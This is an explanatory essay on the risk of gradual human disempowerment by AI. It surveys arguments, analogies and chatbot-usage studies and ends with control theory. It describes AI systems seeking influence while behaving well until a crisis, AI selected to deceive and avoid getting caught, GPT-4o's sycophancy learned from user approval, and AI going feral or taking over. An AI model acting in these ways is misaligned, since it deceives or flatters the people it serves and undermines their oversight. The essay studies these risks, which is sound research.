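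Humanity also has no central body that could notice the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that nobody sets humanity's goals, which emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, culture and institutions. Humanity can therefore lose control through many local decisions to delegate, most of them reasonable. In an extreme case, people would lose the ability to set their own goals as well as to achieve them.

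In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats this outcome as the default if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks this holds even if developers succeed at *alignment*, which means making AI do what its developers or users intend. He also thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began with the problem of proxies. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the results are quick and easy to measure. Nobody can use the same method to learn how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. AI would improve both skills, but persuasion much faster.

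Christiano expected this gap to open across society. Police forces would reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints, and companies would raise profits partly by manipulating customers. For a while, people would notice and would improve the measures or ban the worst abuses. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to work out how to fix it. They would then have to automate the repairs too, and the systems making those repairs would also optimize for a proxy. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and thought that people might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

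Christiano also described a sudden ending, the "bang". Training keeps AI systems that perform well, and a system seeking influence would perform well because this is a good way to gain it. Such systems might be useful and harmless for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might leave society unable to recover if much of its automation failed at once. At that point, the systems would no longer gain anything by behaving well. He added that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

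Christiano's bang requires AI systems that seek influence. The newer argument does not, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours stresses in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, because people could lose their influence even if developers prevented AI from seeking power or scheming. Kulveit and Christiano also explain the slow decline differently. In Christiano's whimper, AI pursues measurable goals that no longer match what people want. In the newer argument, a company's AI could do exactly what the company wants, and the workers it replaced would still lose their bargaining power.

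### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Gradual change could also end in collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *accumulative* risk from *decisive* risk, in which an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt event that destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

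Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people hold more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, fabricated videos are everywhere, and household devices are easy to hack. The collapse then unfolds in five stages:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
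2. Financial markets, already unstable, crash in the blackout.
3. Riots break out. After years of fabricated news, people don't trust one another or the authorities enough to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes, because conditions have changed so much.
5. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

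Gradual change makes this society fragile, but a deliberate attack finally destroys it, so the example does not show a catastrophe without malice. It also depends on each of its five stages following from the one before. If each stage had an even chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3 per cent. Christiano likewise said of his own story that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. Other sequences could end equally badly, so the overall risk could be higher.

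Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that such a shock can cause an unrecoverable collapse, because most governments, power grids and food supplies kept working. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could predict so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should monitor and simulate it, but she accepts that nobody has yet built and validated the necessary models.

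In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of the ways humanity might survive is too simple because it overlooks some of the ways a threat could develop.

Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios call for different precautions. Backup power and slower trading would make the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario less likely. These measures would do nothing for people in Kulveit's scenario, where a stable, wealthy society no longer needs them, and might even make that society harder to change.

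### Disempowerment spirals

Both scenarios need an explanation of why people would not stop the process once it became bad enough. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals*, suggest that some threats damage the very abilities people need to fight them. When organised crime takes over a city, it intimidates witnesses and bribes the police. Each success leaves the city less able to prevent the next one. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that should fight it, and many patients then die of infections that would otherwise have been minor.

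Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, who also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, divide the ability to respond into three parts. *Reasoning* is noticing the problem and working out what to do, *implementation* is having the means to do it, and *coordination* is getting people to act together. AI might affect all three if people relied on it to interpret events, could no longer threaten to strike, and trusted one another less.

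A simple calculation shows how a point of no return can arise. Suppose a city's anti-corruption office has a maximum capacity of 100. Each year, criminals destroy 12 points of this capacity through bribes and threats. The office then recruits and trains staff, which adds a fifth of the capacity it had at the start of the year.

| Capacity at the start | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
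|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 72 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 48 | 39 | 17 | 0 |

The threshold is 60, where the office rebuilds as much as it loses. An office that starts at 50 will eventually fail unless something else changes, even though it has half its full strength and loses only two points in the first year. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas conclude that the critical point usually comes well before the final defeat, and that people should concentrate on catching problems early.

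The result depends on the office having only its own resources to rebuild with. If the national government added five points a year, the threshold would fall to 35 and the office that started at 50 would recover. Cities have driven out criminal gangs, and people leave cults, often with help from outside. Humanity as a whole has no outsider to help it, but some countries may keep their ability to respond after others have lost theirs. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say they have no tight argument that most existential risks work like this, and their examples don't show how often a spiral reverses.

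### Would everyone lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with their paper, he argues that the most convincing versions of the process lead to one of two more familiar dangers. Either a few people end up with nearly all the power, or AI systems that don't share human aims take it.

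His economic argument is that someone must receive the income when wages disappear. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then takes every job and triples output to 300, all of which goes to the owners. Human beings still receive all the income, but a worker who owned no capital now has no income, while someone who owned a tenth of it receives 30 instead of 4.

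Davidson accepts most of the argument as it applies to ordinary people, including the claim that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need, but he doesn't think it applies to everyone. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the states that matter most, and he can't see why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

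Kulveit replied that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he sets neither the rates nor the spending. Likewise, a government's AI systems might serve the institution's interests, leaving a president to approve whatever they proposed. The comparison has a weakness, because English kings were forced to give up power rather than quietly delegating it bit by bit. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs knew that they could be removed too. Davidson also asked why leaders would not see the change coming and alter the AI's instructions.

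Leaders might foresee losing control to AI and accept it. They could choose a century of wealth and power now, even if it meant leaving everything to AI afterwards. Once some leaders had made that choice, the rest would have to match them or fall behind. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also disagree about how to divide the gains. No one has shown that these problems would outweigh leaders' strong interest in staying in charge.

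This objection challenges the fifth step of the argument but barely affects the first three. If a few people keep control, the loss may not be permanent, because they or their successors could share power again. For most people, however, rule by a small group that doesn't need them could be as bad as rule by machines. The practical difference is that preventing rule by a small group calls for limits on the powerful, while preventing rule by machines calls for limits on what anyone hands over to AI.

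### Could people use AI to protect themselves?

A more hopeful objection is that people would have excellent help from AI in keeping their influence. Owners could have AI invest their money, voters could tax the income that AI produces, and everyone could have an AI assistant that represented their political interests. Davidson thinks that wealth, formal authority and well-aligned AI would together be enough to keep institutions serving people. This is an objection to step four, the claim that losses in one domain prevent correction in the others. If people start with strong influence in all three domains, their influence in each could help preserve it in the others.

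The main objection to relying on investments or public payments is that both depend on the state. Shares and pensions are worth something only while a government enforces the owner's rights. Someone who loses her savings today can usually live on her wages, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing else. If everyone depended on investments or public payments, they would all be in the pensioner's position, needing a reliable state more than ever at a time when it had less need of them.

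Ownership may also give investors less control than it appears to. In Christiano's story, investors still own shares in profitable companies and try to use their money to change the world, but the advisers around them persuade them that they have succeeded.

The two sides also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to decide which songs, stories and ideas succeed, even if AI produces nearly all of them. He also expects people who fall for harmful products to do visibly badly, so others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want to buy. Anonymous accounts run by people with very little money already influence the opinions of some of the richest. Davidson objected that humans would still own the AI that produced the culture. But the owners might just want it to attract as much attention as possible, as Facebook's ranking did.

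Much of this disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. A government's AI might obey the president, serve the interests of a ministry, or give equal weight to every citizen. An AI that obeyed the president would make a dictatorship possible, and one that served a ministry might leave no person in charge. Only an AI that gave equal weight to every citizen would protect ordinary voters in the way promised in the objection. Developers could succeed in making AI follow instructions without settling whose instructions it follows.

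People may also be right to hand over many decisions. Davidson thinks that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to let a well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since 1954 has found statistical prediction better than human judgement in some areas. He wants society to capture these benefits, but still worries that companies and states could end up competing until no human is involved. A patient who lets software read her scan loses very little influence if she can still change hospitals or sue.

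Finally, Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People will understand it better once it has begun, and by then millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. He expects these systems either to succeed or to be so badly misaligned that they sabotage the work, which would be an ordinary AI takeover. The idea of a spiral is the best reply to this argument, because the chance to respond may pass while the harm still looks small.

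Davidson tried to build the strongest case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies selling systems that were useful but slightly misaligned. People who used these systems heavily would grow richer and adopt beliefs that justified using them, such as that AI deserves to pursue its own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. Those who objected would use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy. They could warn everybody else, but most people would prefer AI that told them not to worry.

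### Will change be slow enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had far-reaching effects but took decades to produce them. A new AI method can spread among researchers within weeks. Turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change their routines, staff and rules around it. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

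Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and power companies face regulators and lawsuits. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. Part of their evidence was an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

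That figure is now old. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by late 2025. AI can spread faster than electricity did because most people already own the necessary device. But a count of users doesn't show how many courts, hospitals or ministries have changed the way they make decisions, and the forecast is mainly about these institutions.

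The forecast counts against step two, because it implies that AI won't soon remove the need for people, and against step five, because it implies that institutions will have time to adapt before anything becomes permanent. It doesn't refute the argument, because Kulveit and colleagues assume only incremental progress. If AI took over 2 per cent of the remaining human work each year, it would be doing about half of all work after 34 years. Americans would have voted in eight presidential elections by then, plenty of time to change course, but no single year would look very different from the one before, so voters might never treat the change as urgent.

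*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios for relying, explicitly or implicitly, on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or if an early disaster led governments to restrict the technology, AI might never replace enough people for the later steps to follow. Defenders of the scenarios would then have to show that current AI was already enough to bring those steps about.

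### What studies of chatbot users have measured

Evidence about people who hand their judgement to machines goes back decades. Collins lists a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. He also lists a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show whether that confidence reduced critical thinking, since people may trust AI most on tasks that need little thought.

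The largest direct study is by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for false beliefs that the chatbot might encourage, moral judgements that users left to it, and personal decisions or actions that users handed over. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

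| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. The model rated about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent the chatbot's messages almost unchanged. Its advice even covered how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages like these, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring comment.

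These rates could be too low or too high. Users who regret following advice may never return to say so, which would make the true rates higher. The researchers' test of the rating model was also lenient. It measured how often the model came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, which it did more than 95 per cent of the time. A model that rated everything "mild" would come within one level on every conversation that people had not rated "severe".

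Among conversations on which users gave feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average, which fits OpenAI's experience of training a model on users' ratings. They also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why they became more common, but suggest that different people may have begun to leave feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more.

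Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote the study with two others, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, and the study proposes a link between its findings and that paper. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work reflects their members' values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. The study measured conversations with one company's chatbot, but did not test this link or examine whether the users' employers or governments had come to need them less.

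A person can also have accurate beliefs, act on her own values and still be powerless. A dismissed worker, for example, may fully understand what has happened to her. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish what they measure from whether the world matches what people value. The argument about whole societies therefore needs different evidence, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages, and whether governments still change course after a strike or a lost election.

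## Which analogies are used, and how far does each hold?

Nobody has yet seen a society lose control of AI, so people who argue about the danger often reason from something more familiar, such as a frog in warming water or a bus that nobody can stop. Each analogy implies a theory of what goes wrong, and some also imply a remedy. To make these explicit, the table compares the analogies by how many actors there are, what feedback drives the process, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether anyone can steer it. The last row covers AI development itself.

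| Analogy | Actors | Feedback | Reversible? | Who can steer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moloch, a god who trades victory for sacrifices | Many rivals | Reinforcing: whoever gives something up gets ahead, and the rest follow | Not by one rival alone | Nobody inside the competition |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | A boy and an enchanted broom | None: the broom ignores the water level | Yes, with the right spell | The sorcerer, who is out |
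| Monkey's paw | One person and a charm that grants wishes | None until the wish comes true | No | The wisher, before wishing |
| Natural selection | A large population | Reinforcing: whatever leaves more copies becomes more common | Rarely | Nobody in the wild, but a breeder on a farm |
| Boiling frog | A frog and whoever heats the water | Balancing, but too weak: the frog barely reacts to the heat | Yes, while the frog can still jump | The frog, or the person at the stove |
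| Corporation | Owners, managers, staff and customers | Reinforcing: profit pays for growth | Usually | Directors, owners and governments |
| AI development | A few leading developers, several governments and many users | Reinforcing: better models earn money and help to write the next ones | Partly: a company can withdraw a model it runs, but not one that people have downloaded | Developers and governments, each over a part |

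### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander took Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In Alexander's 2014 essay, Moloch is a god who offers power to anyone who sacrifices what they love most. When one competitor accepts and gets ahead, the others have to accept too. Once they all have, nobody is ahead and everyone has given up what they loved most.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* examines Alexander's example of a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. They copy him, and the lake ends up as dirty as before.

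The image of Moloch explains well how people can all hate a result and still keep producing it. Alexander meant the god as a reminder that no such being is in charge. But using a single name makes many different traps look alike, and they need different remedies. In an assurance game, for example, proof that a rival will be careful is enough, but the fish farmers in Alexander's essay need a penalty for polluting.

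Nintil objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that the outlook would be more hopeful if he assumed they were just 95 per cent selfish. In another of Alexander's examples, everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses. Nintil replies that a family would discuss this over dinner, agree not to kill one another, and quietly spread the idea to friends. Real companies also cooperate, as PayPal and its rival X.com did when they merged in 2000 instead of competing until a financial crash ruined them both.

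Neither example transfers easily to AI. Developers in rival countries don't trust one another the way family members do, and Nintil accepts that sects and very oppressive states may be exceptions. A merger ends a damaging contest, but it can also raise prices for customers, as happened when the pricing programs stopped competing.

Alexander also knew that competition has not yet destroyed everything people value. He gave four reasons: spare resources, physical limits, companies' need to please customers and workers, and people's ability to coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken all four. Nintil's evidence of cooperation today therefore counts against the gloomier descriptions of the present, but much less against his forecast. Alexander had little evidence for that forecast either.

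Picturing the problem as a god also suggests that only another god could solve it. Alexander hoped for a "gardener", a superintelligent AI with human values that would rule over all competitors. But the villagers Ostrom studied managed their pastures without such a ruler. A ruler also faces competition, since even a king has to keep his generals and officials loyal.

### The broom and the monkey's paw

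In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used two stories to explain why learning machines could be dangerous. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the spell that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200. His son then dies in a factory accident, and the employer sends the family £200 in consolation.

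In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the broom does what the boy wanted, but for too long. Wiener was concerned with the time needed to intervene. If the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it in his master's library. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A quicker warning and an off switch would have saved the owner.

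In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and learns only when the money arrives that it is compensation for his son's death. He needed to say in advance that he didn't want the money if his son had to die for it. Wiener feared that people would make a similar omission if they had a machine learn nuclear strategy from war games. The machine might win under the game's scoring rules while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

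In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener considered fail-safe devices, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding when it breaks. He thought them useful against dangers engineers already understand, but of very little value against a danger nobody has recognised.

Both stories illustrate a bad proxy well. Facebook's ranking similarly produced the comments the company had asked for, including those from quarrels. But each story has one person with one clear wish, so neither addresses whose instructions an AI system should follow.

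Literal obedience is also a poor description of how today's AI works. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares developing a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but don't design the resulting structure. The finished model can usually work out what a user means by a vague request. Wiener's warning therefore applies better to the rewards used in training than to users' requests. GPT-4o, for example, flattered people although nobody had told it to, after OpenAI rewarded it partly for answers that users liked.

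In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) objects to a related picture, in which one machine pursues one goal to the extreme. He argues that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession. This argument counts against the paperclip scenario only if the rivals are about as capable, and Hendrycks thinks the competition itself would be dangerous.

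### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks bases his argument on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. *Variation.* AI systems differ, because developers and users adapt them to different tasks and set different limits.
2. *Retention.* New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and methods.
3. *Differential fitness.* Some systems spread more than others, because companies copy what works.

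Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will generally make more money, so other companies copy it. After many rounds of copying, the most common systems are those that deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and adds that AI systems could become so embedded in society that people could not reverse their influence.

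Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. His definition is broad enough to include software that takes over someone's job, even if the software has no concept of a human being. This breadth makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but also makes that conclusion less alarming.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that farm animals also meet Lewontin's three conditions. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and an aggressive dog often leaves no puppies. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only when selection is blind.

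Suppose half of all AI systems are reckless and the rest are cautious, and in each generation developers make 10 per cent more copies of a reckless system than of a cautious one. Reckless systems make up 72 per cent after 10 generations and 99 per cent after 50. If fines and lost customers lead developers to make 10 per cent fewer copies of reckless systems instead, the reckless share falls to 26 per cent after 10 generations and below 1 per cent after 50. Both cases meet all three conditions, so the conditions do not determine which kind of system will spread.

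Hendrycks anticipated this objection and replied that developers mostly make the choices competition forces on them, which makes those choices a form of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries, yet both became safer. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation and liability laws also helped, so the examples don't show that competition alone would have been enough.

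Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI has far more uses and could cause harm in many more ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. But the farmers' ignorance did some harm, since some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous.

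Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want AI that kills. People can also select for traits that please them but do them no good. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people find such ears cute, and GPT-4o became sycophantic for much the same reason, because users liked being flattered.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI "went feral", meaning that systems copied themselves and competed without human supervision. Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he also criticised the separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power. He objected that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

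The disagreement is therefore about who controls the copying. Boudry and Friederich observed that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), reports that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. People still decide which models to train and release, so AI remains domesticated by this standard, though they do less of the work themselves. If AI systems took over those decisions too, Boudry and Friederich think selection would still be deliberate rather than blind. That is not very reassuring, because the systems would then be breeding AI for their own purposes.

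### What frogs do in warming water

In the familiar story, a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that is heated slowly, and dies. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz tested this in 1869, heating the water by nearly 4°C a minute. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, but an intact frog tried to escape at about 25°C. A few years later Heinzmann reported that intact frogs stayed in the water if it warmed by less than 0.2°C a minute.

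In 2002 the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians tolerate heat, called the story of the boiling frog entirely incorrect. When researchers warm water by about 1°C a minute, frogs become increasingly active and jump out if the container allows it. The popular version is therefore wrong, though a few old reports suggest that frogs might stay in the water if it is heated extremely slowly.

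Even a true story about frogs would not show how people behave. People do sometimes get used to danger, as the *Challenger* managers did, and the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might cause little alarm. But the story implies that the only problem is failing to notice. The frog only needs to notice the heat, because it can jump out alone. The fish farmers already know the lake is dirty, but if only one of them buys a filter, that farmer loses $300 and still has dirty water.

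### Companies as slow AI

In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI". A company can pursue a goal that few of its employees care about, outlive its founders and replace anyone who objects. Critch's automated companies go further and keep operating after the people have gone. The comparison is also more useful than the fables in one respect, because companies exist and researchers can study them. Facebook's internal documents, for example, show how a company can keep using a bad proxy after its own staff have found the fault.

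Calling a company an agent suggests that it has a single will, but Facebook's data scientists and its chief executive disagreed about what to do. The word fits a market even less well. Unlike a company, a market has no directors whom a court can punish, and nobody could order it to change course.

Nintil stresses that people design companies and can look ahead, while evolution responds only to what has already happened. People could prepare for an approaching asteroid, for example, but natural selection could not. Companies can also learn from one another within months.

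These safeguards depend on a company's employees, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. A company that needs employees also can't act much faster than they can. AI could remove these limits by replacing the employees. Past success in controlling companies is therefore least reliable as a guide to controlling fully automated ones, the kind that worries Critch most.

### Rockets, buses and brakes

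Vehicle analogies imply a view about what people should do. In a 2018 talk, the physicist Max Tegmark repeated one from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and AI safety funder, in which a rocket's crew need powerful engines but must also be able to steer and know where they want to go. Amodei wrote in April 2025, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei concluded that steering was not enough and that developers also needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

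| Vehicle | Driver | Road | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | A crew that can agree on a destination | None: the crew chooses where to go | None after launch, but engineers can postpone the launch |
| Bus, 2025 | An unspecified "we" | Wide enough to allow a choice of route | Too weak to stop the bus |
| Journey, 2026 | Companies and governments that work together | A treacherous stretch | Strong enough to slow down, and best not used to stop |

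Tallinn and Tegmark used the rocket comparison to argue for more work on steering. It shows why more capable technology is not always better. Taken literally, it supports a stronger conclusion, since no responsible engineer would launch a rocket before its guidance system worked. The comparison holds less well for the choice of destination, because a crew can settle that, while people disagree deeply about what they want from AI.

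Amodei's bus analogy makes a different distinction, between stopping AI's progress and steering it. He thought people couldn't stop it, but could change the order in which they built things, what they used AI for and how they introduced it. Above all, he wanted researchers to learn to understand how AI models work internally before those models became overwhelmingly powerful.

How well anyone can steer depends on speed. Suppose a driver sees a wall 60 metres ahead and needs two seconds to react. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 40 metres before she turns the wheel, and she may miss the wall. At 40 metres a second, it travels 80 metres in that time, so she hits the wall however well she drives. In 1960, Wiener used a car and a wall to make this point about machines.

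Amodei's dates raised the same problem. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he would bet that researchers would have a reliable way to read models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. The ability to steer AI could therefore have arrived just in time or several years late.

The 2025 essay already allowed for some braking. Amodei argued that if democracies were a year or two ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to make AI safer, but that if both sides reached powerful AI together, any slowdown would be essentially impossible. His bus was therefore one of several in a race, and how hard its driver could brake depended on how close the next bus was.

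The image hides this, because a bus has only one driver. It also presents a choice as a mechanical fact. In 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A reader can dispute each of these reasons, unlike the fact that a bus's brakes have failed. If the race is an assurance game, believing that it can't be stopped can also help to make that true.

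Amodei also has an interest in the answer, since he runs one of the companies in the race. He acknowledges that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. He rejects an analogy with no driver, in which building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He is right that precautions change the odds, but the dice may still be a fair description for people who have no say in those precautions.

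The choice of analogy can determine which regulator seems suitable. In his earlier 2026 essay, Amodei likened current AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and concluded that governments should be able to block unsafe models, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. He said future AI might be more like nuclear material and need stricter measures. The differences that Boudry and Friederich list also apply to the aviation comparison, because an aviation inspector knows far better than an AI tester what to look for.

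### Can an analogy be evidence?

Hendrycks claims to offer more than an analogy. He argues that a general theory can apply to AI before anyone knows how future systems will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity and Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about DNA. This is sound in principle, because anything that meets a theory's conditions is a case of it and not merely similar to it. But astronomers had long records of earlier eclipses. Nobody has a comparable record of competing AI systems, and we can't work out from the theory alone what developers will choose to copy.

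A comparison with a real case can be weak evidence if the cause that mattered there is also present in AI. Flying became safer partly because crashes are public and airlines pay for them, so it is a poor guide to a slow loss of human influence. People can also pick cases that fit what they already expect, such as social media if they expect disaster or airliners if they don't. A list of risky technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out would be better evidence. Fables can't be evidence, because their authors chose the endings.

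Analogies are more useful as a source of predictions. If Hendrycks is right, developers that loosen the limits on their models should gain customers, and their rivals should then loosen theirs. If domestication is the better comparison, a developer should lose business after a serious, public safety failure, as Pan Am did. A leading developer could test Amodei's claim about the brakes by slowing down and seeing whether the others followed or overtook it.

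## What does control theory say steering requires?

*Control theory* is the mathematics of keeping a system close to a chosen state. It grew out of a device for regulating steam engines, which sped up whenever their load dropped and slowed down whenever it rose. The device adjusted the steam automatically, so nobody had to do it by hand.

In 1788 the Scottish engineer James Watt fitted a *governor* to his engine, which spun two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage partly closed the steam valve, so the engine slowed down. When it ran too slowly, the balls dropped and the valve opened. This is balancing feedback, and it needs three parts:

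- The *sensor* measures the state of the system. In a governor the balls do this, because they rise and fall with the engine's speed.
- The *standard* is the state that the measurement should match. Here it is the engine's normal speed, which the builder sets through the weight of the balls and the shape of the linkage.
- The *actuator* changes the system. Here it is the steam valve.

Even with a good sensor, a system steers badly if its standard is wrong. Facebook's data scientists could measure how its ranking spread false posts, but Zuckerberg judged their fix partly by whether it reduced comments and reshares.

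### Why governors made engines surge

By the 1860s Britain had about 75,000 engine governors, and engineers had found that a governor could make an engine surge. Suppose a factory disconnects a loom and its engine speeds up. The governor begins to close the valve that feeds the engine, but the heavy moving parts take time to respond. By the time the engine is back at its normal speed, the valve has closed too far, so the engine keeps slowing down. The governor then opens the valve too far. If each swing is smaller than the last, the engine settles. If each is larger, the engine lurches between fast and slow, and the swings grow until the governor can move no further.

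The physicist James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) describes four ways a disturbance can behave. It can grow steadily, die away steadily, or swing back and forth with growing or shrinking swings. With a good governor, every disturbance dies away. Making a governor stronger usually helps up to a limit, beyond which the engine starts to jerk violently.

Maxwell calculated this limit for a governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, in which excess speed turns a separate wheel and the wheel tightens a brake. The engine runs steadily only if

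(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M and B are the inertia of the engine and the wheel, meaning how hard each is to speed up or slow down. F is how strongly excess speed turns the wheel, and G is how much braking each turn of the wheel adds. Y is the friction on the wheel. Maxwell suggested increasing this friction by hanging a weight in a thick liquid.

If M, B and F all equal 1, the condition becomes Y² + Y > G. The engine is then steady for G below 2 when Y is 1, and for G below 6 when Y is 2. An engineer who wants a stronger brake may therefore need more friction as well.

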